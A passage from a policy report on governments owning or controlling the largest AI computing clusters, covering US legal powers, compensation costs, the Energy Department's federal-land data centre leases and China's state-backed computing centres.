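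Government funding runs out on the same December date. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension, into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes for the wider package of expiring laws. Congress is also considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April. It would extend the DPA to September 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An early text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of the civilian market in any material to one year, plus up to 180 days if the President reports to Congress that defence requires it.

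Eighteen months is long enough for many training runs. But with that limit, the Hastings-Woodhouse reading could not permanently replace state ownership, because private developers could return to the market afterwards.

### The steel seizure case

A President who wanted to go further without Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production during the Korean War, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government orders. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him.

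Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. He thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. The DPA would support a priority order for computing time, but seizing a cluster would probably fall in the weakest category. In 1952 the DPA included a power to requisition property, which Truman didn't use because his lawyers considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that power expire a year after the ruling, and a court could take this as a decision to withhold it.

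The difficult case lies between the two. If officials ordered a company to devote all its machines to government work indefinitely, the company would argue that the order amounted to a seizure.

Winning in court might not help the company much. Truman held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. In that time, a government could complete a 29-day training run on a seized cluster or copy every model stored there.

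### What the government would owe

Truman could not seize the steel mills without Congress, but Congress could pass a law transferring every cluster above the cutoff to the state, as the 1946 Atomic Energy Act did with plants for fissionable material. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value on the date of the taking, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller and excludes what the state gains from controlling the site.

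The date matters because chips age quickly. Suppose a campus's buildings and power systems cost $30 billion, and its equipment cost $70 billion and lasts five years. If the buildings and power systems hold their value and the equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year, the campus is worth $72 billion after two years. Waiting another year would save the government $14 billion, but the chips would have only two years of use left.

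Chips could also be worth more than this in a shortage. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owner of a requisitioned tugboat for the part of its value that came from the government's own wartime demand. That precedent would help a government whose chip orders had driven up prices. But most demand for AI chips comes from private companies, so owners would have a good argument for the full market price.

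Customers might receive less compensation than owners. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire 1918 output of steel plate. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued and received nothing. A developer that had only reserved computing time could be in the same position, although one with a lease on the building would have a stronger claim. Because Abilene involves a chain of rentals, lawyers would have to work out which kind of right each company held there.

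A licence is much cheaper than ownership, because governments can usually regulate property without paying the owner. It is less clear whether the government could take custody of the machines without paying. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property when it gave union organisers a right to enter farms for part of the year. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections attached to a permit. Regular visits under a licence would probably qualify, but permanent guards who decide what may run on the machines might not.

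Buying by agreement avoids most of these disputes. However, an owner who knows that the government wants one of only four suitable sites can ask for far more than the market price. A statute that allowed a compulsory taking would limit what owners could demand, even if officials never used the power.

### The bill, worked from Paducah

The planned AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky, gives a recent price for building new. Private partners are to develop it on the site of a former federal uranium enrichment plant, and they will bear the $100 billion cost themselves, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. A state that built the same campus would face a similar bill. Brookfield, the investment firm developing the site, estimates that 30% of the money will go on construction and power and the rest on equipment such as chips and servers, according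 to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The campus is to have 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of power, so

$100 billion ÷ 1.8 GW = about $56 billion per GW

If the equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs $14 billion a year ($70 billion ÷ 5). The table scales these figures to 10 GW.

| | Paducah (1.8 GW) | 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and power | $30 billion | $167 billion |
| Equipment | $70 billion | $389 billion |
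| Total to build | $100 billion | $556 billion |
| Replacement each year, five-year life | $14 billion | $78 billion |
| Replacement each year, four-year life | $17.5 billion | $97 billion |

These totals leave out electricity and staff. They also depend on whether a gigawatt refers to the campus's total power or only its computing. The 1.8 GW is total utility capacity, while the partners' joint statement gives "over 1.2 GW of compute capacity". Measured by computing capacity, the price is up to $83 billion per GW, or about $830 billion for 10 GW. Epoch AI's estimates for existing sites work out at about $38 billion per GW of computing hardware. Some of the gap is because Paducah's price includes a large gas plant and batteries. That price is also a developer's round number for a campus due for completion in 2031 or 2032, depending on the announcement.

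Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The 10 GW programme would cost about three-quarters of that. Spread over five years, this is $111 billion a year, or 15% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. The $725 billion also includes ordinary cloud computing and other projects that a policy on the largest clusters would not affect.

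Taking only the biggest existing sites would be cheaper. One version of Epoch AI's list had four sites with more than 500 MW for computing hardware, totaling about 3.4 GW. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, they would be worth about $130 billion new, and less as their chips aged.

### How large a national project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that an American national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private AI chips under it, and have all the money and political support it needed.

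Spending would match the peak of the Apollo moon programme, at 0.8% of American GDP or $244 billion a year, for three years. A fifth would go on things other than hardware, and each year a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing speed as the year before. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers to double the chips' 16-bit speed, would then reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's revenue, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the first calculation's utilisation and number format, that many chips would manage about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is close to the headline figure.

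Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They put the need at 7.4 GW, but 27 million H100-equivalents would take about 23 GW at the ratio of power to computing speed in Epoch AI's data for Colossus 2. They assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and even at that rate a threefold improvement takes more than three years. They also suggest that the government could use the DPA to prioritize its orders for power equipment and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. Title I supports prioritizing the equipment orders, but the requisition power expired in 1953, so officials would have to use priority or allocation orders for the electricity as well.

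The spending comparison is also out of date. Three years at $244 billion is $732 billion, almost what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A government can no longer expect to outspend the industry with an Apollo-sized budget. Most of its advantage would come from combining chips that several companies now use separately. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and think it would speed up progress by about a year. So the legal power to gather existing chips may matter more to such a project than the money to buy new ones.

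### Building just below the cutoff

A legal cutoff gives owners a reason to stay just below it. If the state takes any site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, a company that would have built 700,000 may build 490,000 and put the rest elsewhere. This partly serves the policy's aim of keeping private clusters smaller. But the state would also have to pay for nearly all the country's growth at the frontier, and a company could link several sites of 490,000 unless an aggregation rule counted them together.

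The terms of compensation affect how many owners keep their clusters below the size cutoff for state ownership. An owner who expects years of litigation will stay well below it, but one who is sure of a generous price may cross it on purpose to sell ageing chips to the government.

If companies were avoiding the cutoff, planned sites would cluster between about 450,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, with almost no private projects above that. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, five sites had between 250,000 and 500,000 and four had more. Officials should compare new plans with those filed before Congress began debating the law, because a shortage of power or chips could also stop companies from building very large sites. Cancelled final phases would be another sign of avoidance, especially on campuses that already had the land and grid connection for them.

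Power records would show the same bunching less clearly. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 500,000 H100-equivalents need about 430 MW for the hardware, or 520 to 600 MW with cooling and other overhead. Requests for grid connections would therefore bunch just below that range. If chips became 40% more efficient in a year, the hardware figure would fall to about 310 MW. Satellite estimates are too rough to reveal bunching, so officials would need the owners' chip inventories.

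### Keeping the state's clusters the largest

Buying the largest clusters once doesn't keep them the largest. Suppose the state opens a campus like Paducah that is the biggest in the world and spends $14 billion a year replacing its equipment. On Berg and Ho's assumption about prices, the same money would buy a site 3.7 times as fast after five years. If leading clusters kept growing 2.7-fold a year, as private ones did up to 2025, the largest would be more than 140 times as fast as the state's original site by then.

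To keep up, the state would have to roughly double its spending on equipment every year, so the $14 billion would become about $125 billion after three years. Growth that fast may not last, since private companies also run short of money and electricity, but while it did, Congress would have to approve the state's increases every year. The performance of public machines has grown more slowly than that of private ones. If both kept growing at their rates up to 2025, a state cluster that started level with the private leader would have a fifth of its performance after about four and a half years.

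An enforced cutoff would stop any single private American site from overtaking the state's. It wouldn't stop foreign sites, or several smaller sites used together if the aggregation rule missed them.

Chip delivery records are a better guide to whether the state is losing its lead than construction data, which can miss new chips installed in old buildings. If the average age of the chips at state sites keeps rising, or the government has placed no orders for the newest generation, its lead is probably shrinking. Construction data can still show whether foreign sites are adding halls and substations while the state's sites add none. Each year, officials could also publish the ratio of the largest state cluster's computing speed to that of the largest cluster anywhere else. A ratio below one would mean the state no longer owned the largest cluster.

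## Siting clusters on federal land: the Department of Energy programme

A government that owns frontier clusters needs sites with enough land and electricity, which are scarce. The U.S. Department of Energy has spare land at its nuclear sites, and since 2025 it has invited private companies to build AI data centres there. The programme is the closest American case to state ownership of the largest clusters, because the government owns the land under data centres that could become some of the world's largest. It can help show how much control a government has over clusters as their landlord.

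### The lease terms of January 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14141 told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. Officials were to choose the winning bids by the end of June 2025, and the winners were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027, according to the text in the Federal Register. The winners could own the facilities they built. They would pay all the costs, including market rent for the land and the eventual decommissioning of the site. The leases were also to contain conditions:

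- The company had to follow government security standards for the building, the equipment and the model weights.
- It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, to cooperate in evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site.
- It had to report its investors, and limit the role of any investor the Secretaries objected to on national security grounds.
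- It had to offer the government access to its models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.
- It had to plan how start-ups could rent computing capacity that frontier training did not need.

The security and testing conditions covered models developed "in the course of work performed on the site" as well as those stored there, so a company that copied a model's weights to another building might still be bound by them.

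None of the order's lease conditions let officials approve or stop a training run, and the order did not specify what would happen if a model did badly in a test. The Secretaries could also leave out any condition they thought inconsistent with national defence or the public interest. If officials had signed leases on these terms, they would have learned a good deal about the models trained on federal land but had less power over them than a regulator who approves each run.

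### What the July 2025 order changed

President Trump kept the plan to use federal land, and in April 2025 his administration named 16 Energy Department sites as candidates. But on 23 July he revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14318. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the earlier order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements", meaning its rules on diversity and clean energy. The revocation also ended the conditions on security, testing, investors and access to models.

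The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the department to offer "appropriate authorizations" for its sites after consulting industry. It neither requires nor forbids security or testing conditions for the department's tenants, so the government's control now depends on what officials negotiate in each lease.

The order also gives the government a reason to stay a minor partner. Federal law requires an environmental review of a "major Federal action". Under the order, loans and grants don't count as one if the agency lacks substantial control over how the project uses the money, and officials are to presume it lacks that control if it pays less than half the cost. If the government paid for and owned a cluster, it could not rely on that presumption, so the project might well take longer to approve than a private one on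 the same land.

The department then chose four of the 16 sites to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) dates the requests for proposals to September 2025, although the department dates Paducah's to November. The largest project, which is also the closest to construction, is at Portsmouth in Ohio, one of the 16 sites but not one of the four.

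### Where the projects stand

None of the three projects with a named developer is operating yet. The table shows what their developers and the government have announced.

| | Portsmouth | Savannah River | Paducah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 10 GW | 1 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Stage | Leases signed, construction due to start in late 2026 | Developer chosen to negotiate a lease | Developer chosen |
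| Land | Federal and private | Federal | Federal |
| Buildings | SB Energy | Depends on the lease | Brookfield to develop and operate |
| Power plant | SB Energy to build | Depends on the lease | NextEra Energy |
| Chips | Nvidia systems, owner not named | Depends on the lease | Depends on the tenants |
| Who chooses the tenants | SB Energy, which chose OpenAI | Depends on the lease | Brookfield |
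| Opening | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | No date given | Complete in 2031 or 2032 |

On 20 March 2026, cabinet secretaries and executives held a groundbreaking ceremony at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant. Department of Energy (2026) described a lease of federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Baxtel's trade directory entry *SB Energy* dates the lease to February and lists it as 189 acres for the first data centre building.

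Much of the campus may not be on federal land. In May SB Energy applied to Ohio for a permit to build a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland beside the old plant. The company said the federal and private parts would total 10 GW, but it had not yet decided how to divide that capacity between them, according to WOUB's *A company’s plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*. SB Energy's filing with the federal permitting council, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes about 2,700 acres of private land and asks for no permitting help from the Energy Department. If Baxtel's figure is right and SB Energy leases no more land from the government, federal land will make up less than 7% of the campus.

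In August OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of computing capacity. It wants the capacity for frontier training as well as its products, and SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, according to OpenAI (2026). Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found it unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would stand on the federal site. SB Energy planned to start construction in October, but Baxtel reports that the company said that month that clearing and grading were still weeks away. A term sheet from Pike County (2026), dated 18 November, gives 2026 as the expected start of construction and invites public comments before the county and the company reach a final agreement. Eight months after the groundbreaking, construction had apparently not begun.

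The finished campus would be far larger than any cluster today. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing speed to power, its 8 GW could run about 9.3 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Baxtel lists 17 buildings, which would average about 470 MW each. A building of that size could hold about 550,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed a cutoff of 500,000 by itself. The chips available in 2028 will probably deliver more computing for the same power.

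The government's published rights over these machines are limited. The department's March fact sheet lists SB Energy's commitments, such as paying for new power lines and for faster cleanup of the old plant. One commitment affects the computers by requiring the project to temporarily cut its electricity use or send backup power to the grid during emergencies and extreme weather. None of the listed commitments lets officials inspect or stop a training run. The company also needs an Army Corps of Engineers permit for the private land, but that permit concerns wetlands and streams.

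**Savannah River** is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. The 1 GW data centre would have about 2 GW of its own generation, at first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. MeriTalk reports that Amentum has not yet been awarded a lease, and any agreement still depends on permits and on safety and security reviews. Officials can use those reviews to refuse the project before it starts. Their power to intervene later depends on the lease, which is still unsigned, so they can ask for inspection and stopping rights without reopening a contract.

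**Paducah** also has a developer but no announced tenant. Brookfield will develop and operate the data centre, and the energy company NextEra will build and own 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). State regulators must still approve the power agreement. In July Brookfield was discussing the space with commercial partners, WTOP reported, so the department had apparently left the choice of tenant to Brookfield. The tenant will probably matter more to the government than Brookfield does, because the tenant will decide what to train there. The department expects cleanup of the old plant, including its groundwater, to continue until 2065.

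For **Idaho** and **Oak Ridge**, World Nuclear News reports the department's choice of the sites and the requests for proposals, but names no developer.

Which of these projects are built may depend on electricity supply. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all lacked enough generation for a gigawatt-scale data centre. At that size, the energy infrastructure cost about as much as the data centre. The paper recommended that officials plan the power supply alongside the buildings instead of after the lease, and that the government write guidelines on who is responsible for security and decommissioning. The Biden order had dealt with both responsibilities.

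### The department's own machines

The department has much more control over the computers in its national laboratories, where the government normally owns the building and the machine and a contractor runs them. But El Capitan, the most powerful of these computers in early 2025, is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest private cluster.

In October 2025 the department announced partnerships with Nvidia and AMD to build bigger machines. The largest, Solstice, was planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents if each matches a B200. The AMD partnership covered two computers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. A month later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the laboratories' computers and data for scientists to use in research with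 AI.

Solstice would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity, and less than half that of one average building at Portsmouth. It would exceed the 2023 definition of a large cluster but not a cutoff of 500,000. Companies also provided part of the investment for the partnerships in return for a share of the computing time. A government that wants to own such a machine should therefore check the contract, even when the machine is in its own laboratory.

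### Turning a lease into control

As landlord, the government can usually decide who rents the land and evict a tenant who breaks the lease, which gives it some influence over a cluster. But eviction is a clumsy way to stop a training run, because it takes time and the company can take the chips and the weights with it. The table lists lease clauses that would give the government more influence.

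| Clause | In the Biden order? | What it would give the government |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site and test its models | In part, as cooperation on testing | Knowledge of what the site produces |
| Approve every tenant and subtenant | In part, through the choice of bidder and limits on investors | Power to exclude users |
| Approve training runs above a set size | No | A licence |
| Cut the power or stop a job with its own staff | No | Custody |
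| Buy the chips and buildings at a set price | No | Title, once it pays |
| Receive the chips and buildings when the lease ends | No | Title, after about 20 years |

A right to cut the power may be the easiest clause to add to a lease, because Portsmouth's developer has already agreed to use less electricity in a grid emergency. The lease could define a second kind of emergency, such as a model breaking into outside networks, and let a federal officer on site order the same reduction. The chips would remain privately owned. The lease would also have to restrict copying of the model's weights.

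Only the purchase clauses would make the state an owner, and waiting until the lease ended would be a poor bargain. Chips last about five years, so those installed at the start of a 20-year lease would have been retired long before it ended. The state would get the buildings and whatever equipment the company had bought in the lease's last years, when it had little reason to buy any. A right to buy early would bring newer chips, but at a high price, since a two-year-old campus like Paducah's would still be worth about $72 billion. The clause's main value would be to fix the price in advance, so that the company couldn't demand more later.

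The clause would also have to bind the right companies. At Portsmouth, the department leases land to an affiliate of SB Energy, and SB Energy leases buildings to OpenAI. OpenAI did not name the owner of the chips in its announcement. If only SB Energy signed the option to buy, the government could buy the buildings but might not be able to buy the chips, which could belong to OpenAI or a lender. To cover the chips, the lease would have to bar anyone from installing equipment before agreeing to the same option.

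Lenders and guarantors would resist such terms. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its agreed value (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). SB Energy calls Nvidia a "residual value guarantor" in its prospectus (quoted in Four Points News, *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, 2026). A government right to stop the machines or choose the buyer would make the site worth less to anyone else and increase Nvidia's possible loss, so Nvidia would want a higher fee, or compensation from the government.

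Developers can also avoid strict lease terms by building on private land, as SB Energy may largely do at Portsmouth. The company would pay no property tax on federal land, but this saving is probably too small to persuade it to accept strict terms, such as a federal officer in its control room. Under Pike County's proposed terms, the company would pay $1.5 billion over 15 years in place of property tax on all 17 buildings. At Epoch AI's figure of about $38 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW would cost about $300 billion, so the payments would be half a percent of that.

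Private land next door also limits what a strict federal lease could achieve. If the conditions applied only to the building on federal land, OpenAI could use that building to serve customers and train its most sensitive models next door. To prevent this, the lease would need an aggregation rule that treated the buildings as one site, and the developer would have to accept federal conditions on land it owned.

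A quick connection to the electricity grid is a more valuable offer from the government, since ordinary requests can take years. The department advertises the existing power lines, water supply and fibre at Paducah. Portsmouth's first 800 MW will come largely from the local utility's existing network. The rest needs new gas plants, for which the Commerce Department awarded $33.3 billion of Japanese money under a trade agreement with Japan. All 17 buildings will need the power, whoever owns the land under them, so a condition on that funding could have covered them all. Adding one now would probably require SB Energy's consent, but the government could include one in the terms for the next site.

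## China's state-backed computing centres

While the American programme offers federal land to a few very large private projects, China has spread public money over many sites, most of them much smaller. The state plans where computing should go and finances or owns many of the buildings, but private companies own some of the largest. China's experience is therefore good evidence about broad state investment in computing but weak evidence about a state monopoly on the biggest clusters.

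### East Data, West Computing

The main programme, East Data, West Computing, began in February 2022. According to the Chinese government, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planning agency, and three other departments approved eight computing hubs and ten "data-center clusters". A cluster here is a group of data centres in one area, whose chips need not work on the same job. Four hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The other four cover the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chongqing, which have more customers than the first four regions but less spare land and energy.

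The plan divides work by how quickly a customer needs the result. China Daily (2022) lists background processing, offline analysis and data storage for the northern and western hubs, and services such as telemedicine for the more developed regions. Pre-training would suit the west because no customer is waiting for an immediate result. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports a later plan to put more than 60% of new computing capacity in the eight hubs by the end of 2025.

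Electricity is much cheaper in the west. Computing centres pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai, according to a China Mobile manager quoted in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. At those prices, a site drawing 100 MW all year would save about 390 million yuan ($57 million) by being in Inner Mongolia.

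The saving is small compared with the cost of the site. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 million per megawatt, which also fits Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, the 100 MW site costs $3.8 billion, or $63 million a month over five years. A western site would lose the whole saving if it stood idle for one month a year longer than an eastern one.

### Who pays and who owns

The Chinese term for a site built for AI is "intelligent computing centre". The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with five other bodies, defines it as a facility that combines ordinary processors with AI chips to supply the computing, data and algorithms for AI applications. The definition covers both training and inference and sets no minimum size, so a room with a few hundred chips could qualify.

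The plan aimed for 50 such centres by 2025. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), an official told a conference that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres of all kinds by June 2025. Most of these are presumably ordinary data centres, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI clusters China has.

Working out who paid for these centres is difficult. The ministry's plan calls for government investment funds, bank credit, green bonds and "social capital". The translator explains that "social capital" covers any money from outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks, so a project with no budget money may still belong to the state.

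Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in procurement documents for 2024, ten times the 2023 total, and another 12.4 billion in the first months of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang. The 2024 figure is about $3.4 billion, or half the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus. The whole programme is much bigger. A 2022 state television estimate, cited in Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*, put annual investment above 400 billion yuan for five years. Companies, some of them state-owned, would have to supply most of that.

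| Type of owner | Example | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | Small and medium-sized centres in many provinces | Local officials back the project, often with subsidies, though they may not hold title |
| State telecom company | China Telecom's parks in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | The company, which the central government controls |
| Mixed venture | Chongqing's computing base in Xinjiang | The city plans the base and companies join on market terms |
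| Private company | Alibaba at Zhangbei, Envision at Ulanqab | The company, within state planning rules |

Some state telecom sites are older than the programme. China Telecom was building its Guizhou park in 2013, according to *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), an account by its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud. Counting such sites as part of the programme makes it look more like new construction than it was.

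In a newer case, the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for linking energy and computing, supports a cluster of at least 10,000 AI chips in Xinjiang, far outside the city. Companies are to take part on market terms. The city therefore sets the goal, but the plan alone doesn't establish who would own the machines.

The biggest project belongs to Envision Group, a green-technology company. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and describes it as China's biggest AI computing park. If Envision finishes it, the campus will have more power than Colossus 2 has now, but its computing speed will depend on the chips.

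Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) reports that Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in Zhengzhou, was completed in July and serves the National Supercomputing Internet, a platform for sharing computing capacity. The article does not name the owner, which makes this site harder to classify. Even if every chip matched an H100, the cluster would reach a fifth of a cutoff of 500,000 H100-equivalents. The real fraction is likely smaller because Chinese chips are probably slower.

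### Capacity and use

China's reported AI computing capacity has grown very fast. The end-2025 figure below comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the June 2026 figure from China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), and the September figure from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian report on a Chinese computing conference. The June 2025 figure was calculated from the growth rate in the China Daily article. One exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s.

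| Date | AI capacity (exaflops) | H100-equivalents, if the figure means dense 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 790 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The last column is a guess, because these reports don't specify a number format. At 8 bits, the same totals would represent half as many H100s. The way officials count may also have changed. The 2023 plan set a target of 300 exaflops of total computing by 2025, 35% of it for AI, or 105 exaflops. The reported result was 15 times that, too large a gap to treat as simply beating the target without knowing how each figure was calculated.

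On the 16-bit reading, China had about a tenth of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. A Chinese engineer quoted in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%, but he may have been counting ordinary computing as well as AI computing.

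By September 2026, 52 Chinese centres had more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. A centre with 10,000 chips no faster than H100s would have at most about 2% of the computing speed needed to reach a cutoff of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Most of China's public investment therefore seems to have gone to sites that the ownership proposal would not cover.

Many of these sites had few users. In July 2025, four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20% to 30%. Local governments had cancelled more than 100 data-centre projects in the preceding 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives the same range for some centres in western China and contrasts it with an official goal of more than 60%.

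These percentages are easy to misread, because three different measures are in circulation:

- The share of racks that hold equipment. The 2023 plan used this measure when it asked for stronger justification of new projects in areas below 50%.
- The share of installed capacity that customers use, which is probably what Reuters' sources meant.
- The share of a chip's top speed that a job reaches, which is about 40% in a well-run training cluster.

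A centre with full racks could still deliver very little computing. If customers use its chips a quarter of the time, and the chips reach 40% of top speed when in use, the centre delivers a tenth of its advertised computing. The exaflop totals are theoretical speeds, so they include idle machines.

No comparable national figure for use in 2026 appears to be public. Demand has grown, with Chinese AI services processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day by the end of March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as at the start of 2024. But capacity rose 146% in the year to September, and Chinese leaders still worry about waste. On 16 October President Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab and warned against disorderly expansion, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. On the same day Liu Yunjie, a prominent network engineer, wrote in the Communist Party's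 main theoretical journal that China needed to make more use of its western capacity. That account gives no percentage from either man, so the 2025 figures are the latest available and may well be out of date.

### Selling the spare capacity

The government is trying to put idle centres to use by connecting them. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies on a network to sell surplus computing, and an official at a ministry think tank said that the centres would hand everything over to a single cloud for scheduling. The official plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for interconnecting computing power), is less centralised. It gives each public computing resource a standard identifier so that customers can find it on national, regional and industry platforms. Providers can sell by the card-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip. The plan describes the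 system as market-led and aims to connect most public computing capacity by 2028.

Under this plan the owners would keep ownership of their machines. The national platform would assign identifiers, monitor operations and publish market information, and the regional platforms would match customers with suppliers. The plan doesn't give the national platform the power to refuse a training run. Adding that power would be technically easy once jobs passed through state-run scheduling software, but owners might respond by keeping their machines off the platform.

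By the end of 2025 a trial platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 exaflops, about 7% of the country's AI capacity if all 110 were AI computing. In July 2026 the core node of the supercomputing network came online in Zhengzhou with more than 100,000 AI chips for outside users, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). By September officials had approved 17 regional connection points. The single national platform was still unfinished in late November, when a new government roadmap listed it among the projects to be built, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

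Incompatible chips are the main technical obstacle. Many centres mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, and software written for one type often runs badly or not at all on another. A customer who wants 10,000 identical chips can't use 2,000 each of five kinds without a lot of extra work. The official plan is to make training runs possible across mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips.

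If training one model across many sites worked, it would matter for any law with a size cutoff. The trial platform's 110 exaflops equal about 111,000 H100s at 16 bits, so together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilisation. Liu reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 km apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site, and he wants to combine the nation's resources into something like one immense supercomputer. The translated article gives too little detail to judge the tests, and a result for two well-matched sites would be weak evidence about hundreds of mismatched ones. For now the 110 exaflops are a pool of separate machines. But a government that owned no frontier cluster could one day assemble one from medium-sized centres, so a cutoff needs a rule for counting linked sites together, even when the state owns them.

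### Foreign chips in state-funded sites

In late 2025 China's government told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two sources in a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel orders for them. Officials would review projects further along individually (investingLive, 2025). Global Trade Alert's trade-measures database lists the rule as in force with no end date, but the entry, *China* (2025), was last updated in November 2025. It is unclear whether officials have since granted exceptions, and the order does not seem to be public.

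The rule shows that a state can use a subsidy to control which equipment goes into buildings it may not own. The American government could have put similar funding conditions on the power plants at Portsmouth. The rule is quite blunt, since "any" state funding could cover a small grant to a mostly private project.

The policy cannot explain why centres were idle in July 2025, because it came several months later, but it could make the problem worse if customers prefer Nvidia chips. The Strategist reports that in November 2025 China began to cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, partly to offset the extra power those chips need. A state that chooses its suppliers for strategic reasons may have to subsidise customers to use what it builds.

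### Where the leading models are trained

Little of this public capacity can be tied to China's best-known models. Their developers publish a good deal about their methods but rarely name the data centre where they trained a model or its owner. The table separates reports by companies or analysts from reasonable inferences.

| Developer | Reported | Inference about the owner |
|---|---|---|
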